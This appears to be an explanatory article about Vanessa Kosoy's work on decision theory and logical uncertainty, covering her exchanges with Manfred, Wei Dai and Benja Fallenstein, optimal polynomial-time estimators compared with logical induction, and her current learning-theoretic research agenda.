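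Kosoy and Manfred disagreed about what makes a decision theory correct. For Kosoy, a theory is correct if a precursor can do no better than to build an agent that follows it. If XDT takes one box, it fails this test, because a precursor could build an agent that takes both and gets $1,001,000. If XDT takes both, the second box is empty whatever the precursor builds, and nobody can get more than $1,000. Her test therefore selects a theory that no rival can beat, but its agents get $999,000 less than they would if XDT took one box. Manfred accepted the test as a definition, but described it as a search for a fixed point of a process, whereas he was looking for a maximum. If Omega did simulate the correct theory, Manfred's kind of agent would get much more money. Kosoy's answer is better suited to a programmer, who can choose which agent to build but can't change what the correct theory prescribes.

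Another commenter objected that the argument proved too much, since for any decision theory one can invent a world that punishes it, for example by firing a proton beam at any computer that runs it. Kosoy replied that the beam responds to the agent's algorithm, and that she only wanted a theory that does well when payoffs depend on the agent's decisions. She then raised a harder case herself, in which Omega simulates XDT and penalises the player for making the same choice. If there are two doors and XDT always picks the left one, an XDT player always loses and a player who goes right always wins. Kosoy proposed that XDT choose at random. Every player then has a one-half chance of a penalty, so XDT does no worse than the others.

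Omega could also compare the player's probability of choosing each door with XDT's, and penalise a close match. Kosoy's solution was to give all copies of the agent a shared random "password" that Omega can't see. A commenter objected that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. She answered that the theory would still cover many more problems than causal decision theory does, including Newcomb's. That is true, but the solution excludes predictors that can see everything about the agent.

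Another worry was that UDT agents that recognise their own code can cooperate with their copies, while an agent that looks only at its origin might lose this ability. Kosoy thought it would lose very little. If two agents have matching precursors, an assumption about what one precursor produced also determines what the other produced, so the agents still cooperate. An agent also cooperates with a copy that somebody makes after it is built. The exception is a twin that exists by coincidence, but a precursor would have no reason to want its agent to cooperate with such a twin.

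Wei Dai applied the idea to a human-built AI that meets an alien AI in space. Each can arm itself or not. An armed AI conquers an unarmed one, but if both arm, they only waste resources. Dai read Kosoy's theory as implying that the human-built AI should decide based on how closely its designers' reasoning matches that of the alien AI's designers, and Kosoy agreed.

Dai also found a serious gap in the theory. An agent with more computing power than its precursor can run the precursor and see what it produced. The agent then knows that every supposition about that output except one is false, so the theory has to define what would follow from a known falsehood. Dai had hoped that decision theory could avoid this problem. Kosoy suggested estimating the consequences with only as much computation as the precursor had, and using the extra power to search through more options, but she said she needed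 to think more about it. Her suggestion resembles the fixed logical prior in the digit-of-pi problem.

### Fallenstein's criticism

Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher whose work on logical uncertainty Kosoy had used in her metrics, objected to Kosoy's method because it relied on "logical expectations", which suppose some statement to be true, without defining them. Researchers could therefore argue about what Kosoy's agents would do, but not prove it. Fallenstein recommended toy models with fully specified mathematics, so that a researcher can prove a theorem about the agent's choice or write a program that finds it. Such models also expose hidden assumptions, for example that a decision problem is "fair" and does not punish an agent for its code.

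The criticism applies to the two-box example. Whether the player gets the right answer depends on whether $q_1$ exceeds $q_2$ by more than 0.001, and without a definition nobody can calculate either number. Manfred had made a related complaint, that the field still lacked a reasonable account of logical counterfactuals and that most of Kosoy's formulas did not provide one.

Kosoy agreed with Fallenstein that fully specified models were best, and said she hoped to write soon about her own approach to logical uncertainty, based on complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computational problems require. By the end of 2015 she was publishing on it steadily. GreaterWrong lists *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* on 20 December, *Quasi-optimal predictors* on 25 December, and *Logical counterfactuals for random algorithms* on 6 January 2016.

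### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy and Alexander Appel gave the approach its full form in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). They start with a whole family of questions and a probability distribution over them. Let f(x) be the true answer to question x, for example 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let $D_k$ be the distribution over questions of size k. A program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every efficient program Q,

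$$E_{x \sim D_k}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big] \;\le\; E_{x \sim D_k}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k)$$

where ε(k) becomes negligible as k grows. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. P must be efficient too. In words, P's average squared error is as small as any efficient program can make it, give or take a negligible amount.

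For example, one problem in cryptography is to decide whether a given number leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by N, the product of two large secret primes. A quick test rules out half of the candidates. Exactly half of the rest are squares in this sense, and cryptographers have long assumed that an ordinary computer can't efficiently do noticeably better than guessing which. A program that always answers 1/2 has an average squared error of 1/4. If another efficient program got this down to 0.24, one could say "yes" with the probability it gives and be right at least 51 per cent of the time, which contradicts the assumption. So 1/2 is an optimal estimate, even though each question has a definite answer.

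Now suppose half the questions come with the two primes attached, which makes them easy. The program that always outputs 1/2 is no longer optimal. A better one outputs 0 or 1 on the easy questions and 1/2 on the rest, with an average squared error of 1/8.

Much of ordinary probability theory also holds for optimal estimates. No efficient program can predict the errors of an optimal estimator, because such a program could be used to correct them. So optimal estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B" add up to an optimal estimate for A, apart from a negligible average error. The coin-toss probabilities in Kosoy's 2014 metrics did not have this property.

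The definition is useful only for a family of questions, because for any single question, such as the value of one digit of pi, some trivial program happens to print the right answer.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in the same year, sets a different standard. It assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, with no distribution over questions. *Logical Induction* treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and requires that no efficient betting strategy that risks a limited amount can win an unlimited amount.

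*Logical induction incomplete* describes a trivial program that searches through all proofs and assigns probability 1 to proved sentences, 0 to refuted ones, and 1/2 to the rest. The program gives every sentence a probability but is useless. Suppose that every third sentence in some list is true and the others are false, but the proofs are very long. The program keeps each sentence at 1/2 until it reaches the relevant proof, so a bettor who has noticed the pattern can repeatedly win money from it, which breaks the rule. A logical inductor learns the pattern, often long before it could check the sentences one by one. It may still be badly wrong for a long time first, because the rule allows limited losses.

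The two standards also allow different amounts of computation. A logical inductor may take far longer than the bettors it has to withstand, and Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to construct one. An optimal estimator has to be efficient, like the programs it competes with. Some families of questions may have no optimal estimator, because for every efficient program, a slower but still efficient one does better. Kosoy and Appel proved that optimal estimators exist under certain conditions.

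Their definition met Fallenstein's demand for mathematics precise enough to prove theorems about, at least for estimates. It did not settle Dai's problem, because estimates that are good on average over many questions do not let an agent determine what would follow if one particular program had produced a different output.

### Her research now

Kosoy later adopted a rule similar to Fallenstein's advice. She wrote in a comment that she had decided to publish full posts only when she had substantial new mathematics, with rare exceptions, partly because the field had "too much hand-waving". She admitted that few people follow the proofs.

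Her learning-theoretic agenda concerns what an agent can learn from limited data and computation, and what one can prove about the result. In the same comment, she wrote that nobody knows why deep learning works, or which assumptions about the world it implicitly favours. With a proof that an algorithm prefers simple explanations, one could predict some of its behaviour. For example, after seeing the sun set every day for a million days, it would not confidently expect the sun to stay up on some later day. She had a plan for aligning AI but did not give it "an amazing probability of success", and worried most that time would run out or that developers would bungle the implementation. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to a call from January 2026 for applicants to her mentorship at PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation.
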